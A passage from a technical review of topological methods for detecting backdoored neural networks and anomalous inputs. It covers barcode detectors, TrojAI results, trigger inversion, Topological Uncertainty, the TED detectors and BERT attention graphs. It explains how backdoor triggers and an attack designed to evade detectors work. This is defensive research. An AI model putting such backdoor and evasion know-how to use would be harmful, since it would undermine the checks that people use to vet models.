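| MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| TrojAI Round 1, ResNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.62 | – | 0.87 |
| TrojAI Round 1, DenseNet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | – | 0.69 |

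The first four rows look impressive, though each test set contained only 24 to 28 networks. ULP and the correlation statistics are the fairer comparisons, because Neural Cleanse and DFTND don't use labelled models except to set DFTND's threshold. Barcodes beat both of the fairer baselines by a wide margin. But the correlation baseline doesn't include the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree or anything similar, so the table can't show whether loops were needed or whether a simple measure of how tightly neurons cluster would have done as well.

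The published version adds an experiment on a "label-consistent" attack, in which the attacker puts a faint trigger on images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. On 54 clean and 57 backdoored networks, the barcodes had no advantage over the correlation statistics, since both reached an AUROC of 1.00.

The TrojAI networks were a harder test. They classify invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads, and their triggers are randomly shaped polygons added to 5% to 50% of the training images. On the DenseNet networks in this set, the barcodes' AUROC fell to 0.69, and their accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.63 for ULP. The detector did well on DenseNet networks trained on CIFAR-10, so architecture alone doesn't explain the drop. All of these figures date from 2021 and concern small image classifiers, most with a simple visible trigger, so they are weak evidence about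 the much larger models in use today.

### Labelled models and later work

The greatest practical obstacle is probably obtaining the labelled models. A buyer who has downloaded a single network would need dozens of others with the same architecture and similar training data. About half would need backdoors, and the buyer would have to guess what kind. Producing these models would take an afternoon for a small digit classifier, but it isn't feasible for a large language model.

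*OCGEC* (2023) needs no backdoored networks to build its detector. It trains a set of tiny clean networks on a small amount of clean data, converts their weights into graphs and learns what normal graphs look like. It uses a graph neural network instead of persistent homology, but one could train a detector on the barcodes of clean models in the same way. However, a large clean network might look abnormal simply because it differs from the tiny ones.

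An experiment in *Be Persistent* (2024) comes closest to replicating Zheng and colleagues' work. It applied their feature-extraction method to clean ResNet18 networks and to 70 backdoored ones for each of several attacks, all trained on CIFAR-10. Almost all the attacks left a topological signature, which extends the finding to more attacks but not to larger networks or other kinds of data. *TED++* (2025) continues a separate line of work, topological evolution dynamics, which flags individual inputs to a suspect model rather than classifying the model as backdoored or clean.

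### Barcodes of the weights alone

The barcodes above depend on which images the defender has. Barcodes of the weights would not, and they would be much cheaper to compute. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, proposed such a barcode as a measure of how complex a network is, and used it to decide when to stop training. They take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they start with unconnected neurons and add the connections from strongest to weakest. When a connection of strength w merges two pieces, it ends a 0-bar of length 1 − w. The neural persistence of the layer is

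NP = (Σ (1 − w)^p)^(1/p),

usually with p = 2, where the sum runs over the connections in a maximum spanning tree. To compare networks of different sizes, they divide this by its highest possible value, (n − 1)^(1/p) for n neurons, and average over the layers.

Suppose two neurons connect to two others with strengths 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The four connections form a ring, so the maximum spanning tree leaves out the weakest, and NP = √(0² + 0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.447. Rearranging the strengths doesn't change NP here, but it can in larger layers. Suppose three neurons connect to three others, with four connections of strength 1 and five of strength 0. If the four strong connections link just two neurons on each side, they form a ring, so the tree leaves one of them out and NP = √2 ≈ 1.414. If they form no ring, the tree keeps all four and NP = 1.

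Neural persistence therefore depends mainly on how much the weights vary and whether the large ones are concentrated on a few neurons, as Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) show in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*. They trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers of weights and 60 with one, then randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling removes any concentration but leaves the variance unchanged.

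Shuffling changed neural persistence substantially in the single-layer networks. In the deeper networks, it had a detectable effect on the first layer in 60 of 72 statistical tests, but on later layers in none of 144. The changes in later layers were mostly below 0.02, no more than the variation from retraining the same network. When there is no concentration to measure, neural persistence roughly tracks the variance of the weights. Variance also worked about as well as neural persistence for deciding when to stop training. It ended training two epochs later on average, with slightly better test accuracy.

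No one appears to have published a test of neural persistence, or of any other barcode of the weights alone, as a backdoor detector. Rieck and colleagues did not propose neural persistence for that purpose. Girrbach and colleagues designed a replacement that standardises the weights and follows paths through the whole network, but they used it to detect corrupted images.

If neural persistence is close to variance in deep networks, it could probably detect only backdoors that noticeably change the spread of the weights. *DeBUGCN* (2025) suggests that such detection would be unreliable. In the final layer of its image classifiers, the most extreme weights tended to differ between clean and backdoored networks, but either could have the more extreme ones, and the pattern did not hold for every pair of networks even within one type. The detector in *DeBUGCN* therefore applies a graph neural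 network to the weights instead of relying on their distribution.

### Searching for a compact trigger

A defender can also try to reconstruct the trigger, which is called trigger inversion. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses persistent homology to guide this search. The method, which Reese and colleagues call TopoTrigger, computes the barcode of a candidate trigger rather than of the network.

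The search starts with a clean image x and builds an altered one, (1 − m)x + mθ. The mask m determines where the candidate trigger is and the pattern θ determines what it looks like, just as in the attacker's own recipe. Gradient descent then adjusts m and θ to minimise

L = L_flip + λ₁L_div + λ₂L_topo + R(m).

L_flip is the network's score for the correct class, so reducing it pushes the network towards a different answer. Hu and colleagues do not specify that answer, so they do not have to try every class, but the search may settle on the wrong one. They therefore search three times, and L_div rewards each new candidate for differing from the previous ones. R(m) penalises large or spread-out masks.

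L_topo penalises masks that consist of several separate pieces. During the search, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. As a threshold falls from 1 to 0, the pixels above it form pieces. A piece appears at each peak in the mask's values and ends when it meets a piece with a higher peak. Each piece has a bar, whose length is the range of thresholds over which the piece lasts. L_topo is the sum of the squared lengths of all the bars except the longest.

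For example, three peaks in a row might have heights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, with low points of 0.2 and then 0.3 between them. The lowest peak's bar runs from 0.4 to 0.3 and the middle one's from 0.7 to 0.2, so L_topo = 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26. Gradient descent lowers the two smaller peaks and raises the low points until the extra pieces vanish or join the main one. The trigger can still have any shape, as long as it is in one piece.

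Hu and colleagues then describe each candidate by its size, position, number of pieces and effect on the network's answer. They use these descriptions from labelled models to train a classifier. On TrojAI Rounds 1 to 4, with about 1,000 networks each, the classifier's AUROC was 0.90, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92. The best of five baselines in each round reached 0.71, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58.

Topology accounts for only a small part of this lead. On Round 4, Hu and colleagues removed each term in turn and varied the number of labelled models:

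| Labelled models | Full method | Without topology | Without diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

With 800 models, removing the topological term lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89. This drop is smaller than the standard deviation between test runs, which was 0.06 for the full method. But the score fell at every number of models tested, so the benefit is probably real. The term also shortened the search from about 50 steps to about 30. Removing the diversity term hurt performance more.

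The labelled models matter far more than either term. Without labelled models, the AUROC on Round 4 was 0.63, against 0.58 for Neural Cleanse, and Hu and colleagues call the performance of all the methods in this setting unsatisfactory. The accuracy they quote for a rival trigger inversion method by Shen and colleagues was within two percentage points of their own in every round, though the test procedures differed slightly.

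Some triggers also don't fit the assumption of a compact mask. From Round 2 onwards, a colour filter over the whole image activated some backdoors. A filter has no location or shape, so Hu and colleagues had to write a separate search for these backdoors, without a topological term.

### What TrojAI found as models grew

TrojAI began with detection, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of AI and attempts to remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues identify two main strategies for detection, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis is fast and needs no inputs, but it became much less effective on large, complex networks, where the traces of a trojan were no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the contest rounds, especially as models grew.

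This is discouraging for barcodes of the weights, which would be a form of weight analysis and would presumably lose effectiveness in the same way. TopoTrigger uses trigger inversion, the more successful approach, but its ablation suggests that inversion works nearly as well without topology. Zheng and colleagues' detector fits neither category, since it needs inputs but doesn't search for a trigger, so the programme's comparison provides little evidence of how it would scale.

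Neither strategy solved the problem for language models. TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA, one of the first with weights open to researchers, in February 2023. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models are an unsolved security problem. The number of possible prompts is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. In their view, this makes traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Researchers nevertheless proposed new detectors for language models in 2026.

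Techniques that worked in one domain often failed in another, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them. TopoTrigger is hard to adapt from images to text because words are discrete and can't be changed gradually as pixels can, and because a topic of conversation, unlike a patch on an image, has no outline to keep compact.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

The accidental shortcuts that TrojAI calls natural trojans make it harder to define a false alarm. In a contest, flagging an honestly trained network that has a natural trojan counts as an error. But someone deciding whether to deploy the network would want to know about this weakness, because attackers can exploit it. Reese and colleagues say some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws.

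Natural trojans are a serious source of false alarms for a defender trying to establish whether a supplier has tampered with a model. Hu and colleagues list two other sources that affect trigger inversion: adversarial noise, which can change almost any network's answer, and alterations to the object itself, such as painting over the symbol on a road sign. They train their classifier partly to tell these from real triggers.

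Barcodes of neuron correlations may have the same problem. If a backdoor creates a link between early and late layers because the network relies on one simple local feature, an accidental shortcut could create a similar link. *Be Persistent*, which is mainly about shortcuts in general, found topological signatures in two other case studies as well as in backdoored networks. Zheng and colleagues trained their clean networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are tidy, standard datasets, so the detector may flag clean networks trained on messier data more often than their scores suggest. A stricter test would include clean networks with known accidental shortcuts and report how many the detector flags.

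## Flagging unusual inputs to classifiers

A user who cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor can still check the inputs it receives. The check compares the network's response to each input with a record of its responses to normal inputs, so it doesn't require a collection of labelled networks. The first topological detectors of this kind looked for adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that even a network without a backdoor misclassifies them.

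### Activation graphs

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, turned a network's response to one image into a graph, later called an activation graph. As in the later graphs of Lacombe and colleagues, each connection's strength is the absolute value of its weight times the incoming activation, so a strongly suppressing connection counts as much as a strongly exciting one. They computed the 0-bars by adding the strongest connections first. They also computed loops, but these helped detection little.

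Their network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones. The larger fully connected layer had about 26 million connections (25,088 × 1,024), so they kept only the strongest 1% of connections in each layer. They then combined the pieces whose bars were longer than a threshold λ into a small subgraph. Unlike a barcode, the subgraph records which neurons are involved, so it can distinguish two inputs whose barcodes are similar but come from different neurons.

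One detector learns which neurons usually appear in the subgraph for each digit. It flags an image if the neurons in that image's subgraph best match a different digit from the one the network chose. Another detector counts the edges in the subgraph, because adversarial images tended to produce more of them. The detectors were tested on 450 clean MNIST images and 450 adversarial ones.

Edge counting worked best. When the adversarial images made the network confidently wrong, edge counting was right 98.4% of the time, with 14 false alarms and no misses. On subtler adversarial images, it was right 96.9% of the time, with 18 false alarms and 10 misses. Matching neurons to digits missed 6 of the images that made the network confidently wrong and raised 61 false alarms.

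However, edge counting was very sensitive to λ. On the subtler images, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.05 increased the misses from 10 to 158. Raising it above 0.1 left no edges for clean images. Gebhart and Schrater compared these settings on the same test images that produced their best results, so those results are probably optimistic.

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple classifier to predict an image's class from its subgraph alone. The classifier recovered the true class for 70% to 83% of 2,000 adversarial images, depending on the network and dataset. They concluded that an adversarial change mainly disturbs the structure that the original image activates, rather than adding the structure of the wrong class.

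This suggests flagging any image on which the network and the subgraph classifier disagree. But one of the MNIST networks was 97.6% accurate on normal images, and its subgraph classifier 89.3%. If both figures hold for the same images, the two would disagree on at least 8.3% of them, a high false alarm rate for a monitor.

Gebhart and Schrater's method also takes a lot of computation, because its graph covers the whole network and changes with every input. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) argues that this makes the method impractical for networks of more than three or four layers. It proposes selecting a subset of the edges before computing the persistence diagram.

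### Topological Uncertainty

Lacombe and colleagues reduce the computation by building a separate activation graph for each pair of neighbouring layers and keeping only the weights of its spanning tree. Their score, Topological Uncertainty, measures how far these weights are from their usual values.

Suppose a layer has two input neurons, with activations 1 and 2, and two output neurons. The first input neuron's weights to the two outputs are 0.5 and −1, and the second's are 1 and 0.1. The edge strengths |W(i, j) · x(i)| are then 0.5, 1, 2 and 0.2. The maximum spanning tree omits the weakest edge and keeps the other three, with strengths {2, 1, 0.5}.

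If the first activation triples, the edge strengths become 1.5, 3, 2 and 0.2, and the tree's weights become {3, 2, 1.5}. Each sorted weight is 1 higher than before, so the distance between the two barcodes is √((1² + 1² + 1²)/3) = 1.

To set up the detector, the user runs training data through the network and groups it by predicted class. For each class and layer, the user averages the largest tree weights, then the second largest, and so on. If two training images gave {2, 1, 0.5} and {4, 2, 1.5}, for instance, their average would be {3, 1.5, 1}. These averages are all that the user has to store. The Topological Uncertainty of a new input x is

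TU(x) = (1/L) Σ Dist(D_ℓ(x), D̄_ℓ,k),

where D_ℓ(x) is the list of tree weights at layer ℓ, k is the class that the network predicts for x, D̄_ℓ,k is the stored average for that class, and the sum runs over L layers. If the distance is 1 at one layer and 0.4 at another, TU is 0.7. The user flags inputs whose TU is above a chosen percentile of the training scores.

Sorting the weights discards the information about which connection each weight belongs to. In the example, changing the activations from 1 and 2 to 2 and 0.5 gives edge strengths of 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.05. The tree's weights are still {2, 1, 0.5}, so the distance is 0, although the first neuron is now much more active than the second.

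However, TU is very sensitive to the overall size of the activations, because doubling every activation in a layer doubles every tree weight. The average size of the activations would therefore be a useful baseline, but Lacombe and colleagues did not include it.

### How well it detects unusual images

Lacombe and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, taken from a TensorFlow tutorial, on CIFAR-10 photographs and then gave it six other kinds of image. They compared topological uncertainty (TU) with only one baseline, softmax confidence, which is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. Low confidence was treated as the sign of an unusual input. The table shows the AUROC of both methods and the FPR95 of TU.

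| Unusual images | Confidence, AUROC | TU, AUROC | TU, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.583 | 0.947 | 25.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.549 | 0.864 | 65.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.272 | 0.882 | 18.8% |
| Uniform noise | 0.318 | 0.802 | 59.1% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 0.276 | 0.658 | 83.6% |
| DTD (textures) | 0.326 | 0.573 | 90.3% |

TU beat confidence on every dataset, but it was of little use on the last two. Its FPR95 on those was 83.6% and 90.3%, only slightly better than the 95% expected from random guessing. Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge that the method performs poorly on textures.

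Like CIFAR-10, these two datasets consist of photographs, whereas the others look very different from ordinary colour photographs. Images of handwritten digits, for example, are mostly black, which could easily change the overall size of the activations. TU may therefore be detecting fairly crude differences between images.

The baseline is also weaker than it first appears. An AUROC below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident on the unusual images than on normal ones. Treating high confidence as the warning sign would have given an AUROC of 0.724 on street numbers and 0.674 on textures, better than TU on both, though a defender could not have known in advance to reverse the score.

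TU had its best results when Lacombe and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of molecules represented as graphs, then tested each on the other set and on random graphs of similar size. TU's AUROC was at least 0.998 in all four tests. Confidence had an AUROC between 0.011 and 0.017 in three of them, so reversing the confidence score would have given at least 0.983.

One of their additional results cannot be correct as reported. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, they report an FPR95 of 0% and an AUROC of 0.64 for confidence, but a detector with an FPR95 of 0% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95. The figures they report for TU, an FPR95 of 5% and an AUROC of 0.98, are compatible with each other.

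Lacombe and colleagues chose confidence as the baseline because, like TU, it works on an already trained network. But it was not the strongest such method in 2021. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* had improved on plain confidence in 2017 without retraining the network. Without a comparison with a stronger method like this, the results do not show that TU is a competitive OOD detector.

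TU may be more useful for noticing that a network is becoming unreliable. Lacombe and colleagues inverted up to 500 randomly chosen pixels in MNIST test images. The network's accuracy fell sharply and TU rose, while confidence stayed close to 1. When they blurred the images instead, confidence also fell with accuracy, so TU's advantage over confidence depends on the type of damage.

They also trained 45 networks, each to distinguish a different pair of digits, and gave them unlabelled images of one pair at a time. On average, the five networks with the lowest TU were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Choosing networks by confidence instead gave a difference of 6.6 points, and a perfect method would give about 50. TU therefore helps somewhat in choosing a suitable network, but it is far from reliable.

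### Groups of images in a wider network

Graphs that join only neighbouring layers also cannot capture skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past the next and are found in many modern networks. Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* and avoid the problem by treating images, not neurons, as points. Each image's position is given by its 512 activations in the layer just before the output of a ResNet18.

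They started from an earlier finding that a well-trained network simplifies the shape of its training data and gathers each class into a single compact piece. They expected the network to do this less well for unfamiliar images, which would leave longer 0-bars. To test this, they trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. The unusual images came from EMNIST, which extends MNIST with handwritten letters, and from CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other categories.

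For each dataset, they drew 50,000 random groups of 150 images and computed each group's barcode. The table shows the 95% intervals for the mean length of the 0-bars.

| Images in the group | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.000–1.118 | 1.452–1.586 |
| Normal test images | 0.996–1.113 | 1.529–1.719 |
| Unusual images | 1.303–1.460 | 2.272–2.460 |

The unusual images are clearly separate in both cases. If the intervals contain the middle 95% of groups, as the plots suggest, a threshold of 2 for the CIFAR-10 network would miss at most 2.5% of the unusual groups and flag at most 2.5% of the normal test groups.

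The longest 0-bars overlapped much more in length, and for MNIST they were usually longer in the training data than in the unusual images. Datta and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme outliers. The 1-bars were short for every dataset and showed no clear difference.

The useful signal is therefore how spread out the images are, and ordinary nearest-neighbour distances might measure this just as well. A detector could also use these distances to flag a single image whose activations are far from those of the closest training image. Datta and colleagues did not compare their measure with this or any other detector.

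The tests also used only groups that were entirely normal or entirely unusual. A real batch would usually contain both, and a few unusual images might hardly affect the average. For the CIFAR-10 network, the middle of the interval is about 1.62 for normal test groups and 2.37 for unusual ones. If the average rose in proportion to the number of unusual images, a typical group of 150 would need about 19 of them to exceed the normal range. The real number could be lower, because an unusual image surrounded by normal ones may be especially far from its neighbours. Either way, this measure is unlikely to reveal a single triggered image.

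Because training and test images differ, the detector's threshold should be set using images that the network did not see in training. A user who calibrated the CIFAR-10 detector on training images might set the threshold at the top of their range, 1.586. The middle of the range for normal test images is already above that, so the detector would probably flag most groups of ordinary new images. Lacombe and colleagues appear to have used training images as the normal cases in their OOD tests, which could make their false alarm rates too low.

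### Networks with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over each weight rather than one fixed value, as in an ordinary network. The distribution represents how uncertain the weight's value remains after training. Researchers can sample many slightly different networks from these distributions and compare their responses to the same input.

Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine this idea with activation graphs. They draw 30 networks, compute the maximum spanning tree at each layer as Lacombe and colleagues do, and measure how much the sorted tree weights vary between draws. Predictive topological uncertainty is the average of this variance over the layers:

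pTU(x) = (1/L) Σ Var_θ[D_ℓ(x, θ)],

where θ stands for one draw of all the weights. Suppose two draws gave the lists {2, 1, 0.5} and {3, 2, 1.5} for the same input. Their mean is {2.5, 1.5, 1}, and every entry differs from it by 0.5. The variance at that layer is therefore 0.25, using the same distance as before.

TU measures how far the response is from the average for the predicted class, while pTU measures how much the response varies between networks drawn with different plausible weights. A very unusual input could therefore have a low pTU if all the drawn networks responded to it in the same way.

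Yeh and Yang test whether two datasets differ, rather than setting a threshold for single inputs. They compute pTU for every input in both datasets and measure the distance between the two sets of scores. They then shuffle the scores between the datasets many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the original, and they conclude that the datasets differ if it is below 0.05.

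They converted all images to 28 × 28 greyscale, trained small fully connected networks on SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and tested each network on these datasets and on CIFAR-10. In all nine cases where the test data came from a different dataset, the reported p-value was 0.026 or lower. When the test data came from the same dataset, the p-values were 0.976, 0.946 and 0.053. The last, for Fashion-MNIST, was very close to a false alarm.

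They write that the test failed to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but the p-value in their table, 0.026, is below their threshold. They attribute the supposed failure to the SVHN network's low accuracy (70%). Either way, this pair was the hardest for the method.

The test is also fairly easy, because handwritten digits on a black background differ from greyscale photographs in many simple ways. Comparing average brightness might be enough to tell them apart. Yeh and Yang did not compare their method with other OOD detectors or with general statistical tests for whether two samples differ. A low p-value also doesn't mean the difference is large, because even a tiny difference becomes significant if the samples are big enough.

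Yeh and Yang also prove a stability theorem, which they describe as the theoretical basis for the test. Under this theorem, the distance between two distributions of pTU is at most a constant times the distance between the two distributions of inputs. Similar datasets will therefore have fairly similar scores. The theorem does not guarantee that different datasets will have different scores, which is what detection requires.

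The test's sensitivity also depends on how the network was trained. In a further experiment, Yeh and Yang added noise to Fashion-MNIST images and found that the test detected the change more often as the noise increased, but less often when the network had been trained with mild noise. They interpret this as greater robustness, which is reasonable if the network still classifies the noisy images correctly. But it makes the test less sensitive for a user who wants to detect any change in the data.

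### Topological Evolution Dynamics

*Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents TED, a method designed to detect triggered inputs, unlike those above. It follows an input through the layers and checks whether the input stays close to the class the network finally assigns to it.

The defender needs a small set of clean images with known labels, and stores their activations at every layer. TED then handles a new input as follows:

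1. Run the input through the network and note the predicted class.
2. At each layer, sort the stored images by the distance between their activations and those of the new input.
3. Record the position of the closest stored image that belongs to the predicted class. This is the input's rank at that layer.
4. Compare the list of ranks with the lists that clean images produce, and flag the input if it does not fit.

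The last step uses principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the ranks of clean images vary together. A list of ranks that does not follow these patterns counts as an outlier.

A backdoored network classifies the marked 9 as 0. The input still looks like a 9, so in the early layers its nearest neighbours are mostly 9s, and the closest 0 might be the 60th nearest image. In later layers, the trigger moves the input towards the 0s. The rank of the closest 0 over four layers might be 60, 45, 20 and 1, whereas for a genuine 0 it might be 3, 1, 1 and 1.

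Mo and colleagues call TED topological because it considers which images are neighbours, not exactly how far apart they are. It does not use persistent homology. Ranks have a practical advantage over TU because multiplying all the distances at a layer by the same number does not change the ranks.

To test TED, Mo and colleagues designed a new attack that is unusually hard to detect. A second network generates a different trigger for each image, and each trigger works only on its own image and only if that image belongs to one victim class. To get this behavior, they train the classifier to answer correctly when a trigger appears on an image from any other class or on an image it wasn't made for.

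Each detector received 1,000 clean images and a threshold set to flag 5% of normal images. The test set for each network contained 2,000 images with a working trigger, 1,000 without a trigger and 1,000 with a trigger that had no effect because the images came from other classes. The networks classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB traffic signs. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector flagged, in that order.

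| Detector | Working trigger | Ineffective trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100 / 100 / 100 | 1.3 / 4.0 / 0.9 | 5.0 / 5.5 / 4.6 |
| Beatrix | 82.5 / 90 / 100 | 4.3 / 46.7 / 62.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 / 4.1 |
| SCAn | 44 / 36.5 / 99.5 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 5 |
| STRIP | 0.5 / 0 / 0.5 | 4 / 7 / 4 | 5.5 / 6 / 5.5 |
| SentiNet | 2.8 / 6.8 / 5.3 | 4.5 / 5 / 5 | 4.5 / 4.5 / 5.5 |

TED detected every working trigger, with a false alarm rate not much above the expected rate. STRIP and SentiNet failed almost completely because they rely on the trigger dominating the network's prediction. STRIP, for example, overlays other images on the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, but these triggers stop working when another image is mixed in.

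Beatrix, which compares correlations between the network's internal features, flagged 62.6% of the traffic signs that contained a trigger but were still classified correctly. Mo and colleagues count such images as normal, which makes Beatrix look worse than it may be in practice, because a defender might well want to know about a trigger even when it has no effect.

### Too few neighbours and a tube around the data

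The same team designed both TED and the attack, so these results do not show how well TED works against other backdoors. *TED++* reports much less favourable results from testing TED against nine attacks on ResNet-18 networks, with far fewer clean images. With 20 clean images per class, TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.9996 against the attack that Mo and colleagues designed, but only 0.743 against another attack that works on selected classes.

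One reason is that distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions. The squared distance between two points is the sum of one term per dimension, and random differences between the terms tend to average out. If every coordinate comes independently from the same normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is about 52% of its mean in two dimensions, but only about 3% in 512. All the points are then almost equally far apart, so small differences can decide which one is nearest. Activations are not independent, so the effect is milder in a real network.

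Ranks also discard the distance itself. A triggered input can be far from all the clean images, but TED still gives it the lowest (best) rank if its nearest neighbour among them is from the predicted class. In some layers of a CIFAR-10 network with a trojan, most of the poisoned images had moved away from the clean ones but still had the lowest rank.

The TED++ method solves this by adding a limit on distance. It assumes that the activations of each class lie close to a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and it surrounds this surface with a tube. An input inside the tube for its predicted class keeps its usual rank, while an input outside gets the worst possible rank, equal to the number of clean images.

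The defender has only a few points from which to estimate the surface. At each layer, the method therefore takes the half of each class's clean images nearest to the input and finds the greatest distance between any two of them. The radius of the tube is the largest of these distances across all classes. The input is outside the tube if it is farther than this radius from the closest clean image of the predicted class.

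For example, with ten classes and five clean images of each, the method uses the nearest three images in each class. If the greatest distance between any two of these in the same class is 3.1, an input 4.5 away from the closest image of its predicted class gets a rank of 50, even if that image is its nearest neighbour overall. The remaining steps are the same as in TED.

The improvement is greatest when clean images are scarce. The table shows the average AUROC over the nine attacks.

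| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The tube doesn't help against every attack. With five clean images per class, TED did better than TED++ on CIFAR-10 against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image (0.992 versus 0.921). On traffic signs, TED also did better against the attack that Mo and colleagues designed (0.9996 versus 0.958). This may be because a tube estimated from so few images wrongly excludes some normal inputs.

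The strongest competitor was IBD-PSC, which amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the answer stays the same. Given five clean images per class, TED++ had an average AUROC of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on GTSRB, compared with 0.89 and 0.84 for IBD-PSC. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, IBD-PSC was better against three of the four attacks tested. TED++ had the higher average there, 0.89 against 0.82, only because IBD-PSC scored 0.34 on the attack by Mo and colleagues. A defender who expected simpler attacks might therefore prefer IBD-PSC.

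TED and TED++ need clean images of the predicted class, which a defender may not have. If there are none, TED++ replaces the prediction with the most probable class that has clean images. When 40% of the classes had no clean images, its average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on GTSRB.

This reliance on classes also makes the methods hard to apply to a chatbot, which doesn't sort its inputs into a fixed set of categories. TU has the same limitation, since it compares each input with the average for its predicted class. Attackers may also be able to adapt. *TED-LaST* (2025) warns that they can distort the patterns TED relies on.

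## Features of attention graphs in language models

Attention graphs link the tokens of a text by how strongly they attend to one another. Unlike Topological Uncertainty and TED, they don't require a predicted class, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

### From an attention table to 0-bars

The weights in each row of an attention head's table lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For a text of three tokens, one head might produce these weights:

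| | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **chase** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **cats** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

As before, the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the larger of their two weights, so "dogs" and "chase" are 0.4 apart, "chase" and "cats" are 0.6 apart, and "dogs" and "cats" are 0.8 apart. The calculation doesn't use the weights on the diagonal.

As the threshold rises, "dogs" and "chase" merge at 0.4 and "cats" joins them at 0.6. The finite 0-bars therefore have lengths 0.4 and 0.6, and the third 0-bar never ends. The last edge enters at 0.8 and closes a ring, but the triangle fills in at the same threshold, so there is no 1-bar.

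These lengths depend on how one combines the two weights. Averaging them instead of taking the larger one would give bars of 0.55 and 0.75 for the same table.

The features of an attention graph also depend on the length of the text. If every token spread its attention evenly over n tokens, each weight would be 1/n and each distance 1 − 1/n. Ten tokens would then give nine finite bars with a total length of 8.1, and 100 tokens would give 99 bars with a total length of about 98. A detector that uses such totals may be measuring little more than the length of the text.

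### Machine-written text and altered reviews

*Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2021) used BERT's attention graphs to distinguish human writing from the output of two early text generators, GPT-2 and GROVER. A linear classifier trained on the graphs' features was right 87.7% of the time on web text, compared with 88.7% for a version of BERT trained fully on the task. On product reviews and news, both methods were right only 60% to 64% of the time.

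By itself, the total length of the 0-bars, which is the length of the minimum spanning tree, gave 82% accuracy on web text. Leaving out the loop-based features saved a lot of computation and reduced accuracy only slightly. Kushnareva and colleagues also tested what the features encode and found information about sentence length and the depth of the grammatical structure, but little about meaning.

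Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, trained a classifier on images of the barcodes to identify whether film reviews were positive. They then used software to alter 89 reviews so that BERT's classification changed. The topological classifier's output stayed the same for 46 of them, although its graphs came from the same BERT model that the changes had fooled. This result is less impressive because the software selected changes to fool BERT, not the topological classifier. Perez and Reinauer did not try to detect the altered reviews, but suggested doing so in future work.

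In a separate task, judging whether sentences were grammatical, they could keep only ten of the 144 heads without losing accuracy. The best heads directed almost all their attention to the separator, a marker that BERT adds at the end of a text. The graph of such a head is a star with the separator at its centre, and the length of each finite 0-bar is the distance from one token to the separator.

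### News as the normal data

Pollano and colleagues used these features to build an OOD detector that needs no abnormal examples. Their normal data were headlines and abstracts of HuffPost news articles on politics and entertainment. They tested the detector on three kinds of shift, from most to least distant from the normal data: IMDB film reviews, summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and HuffPost business news.

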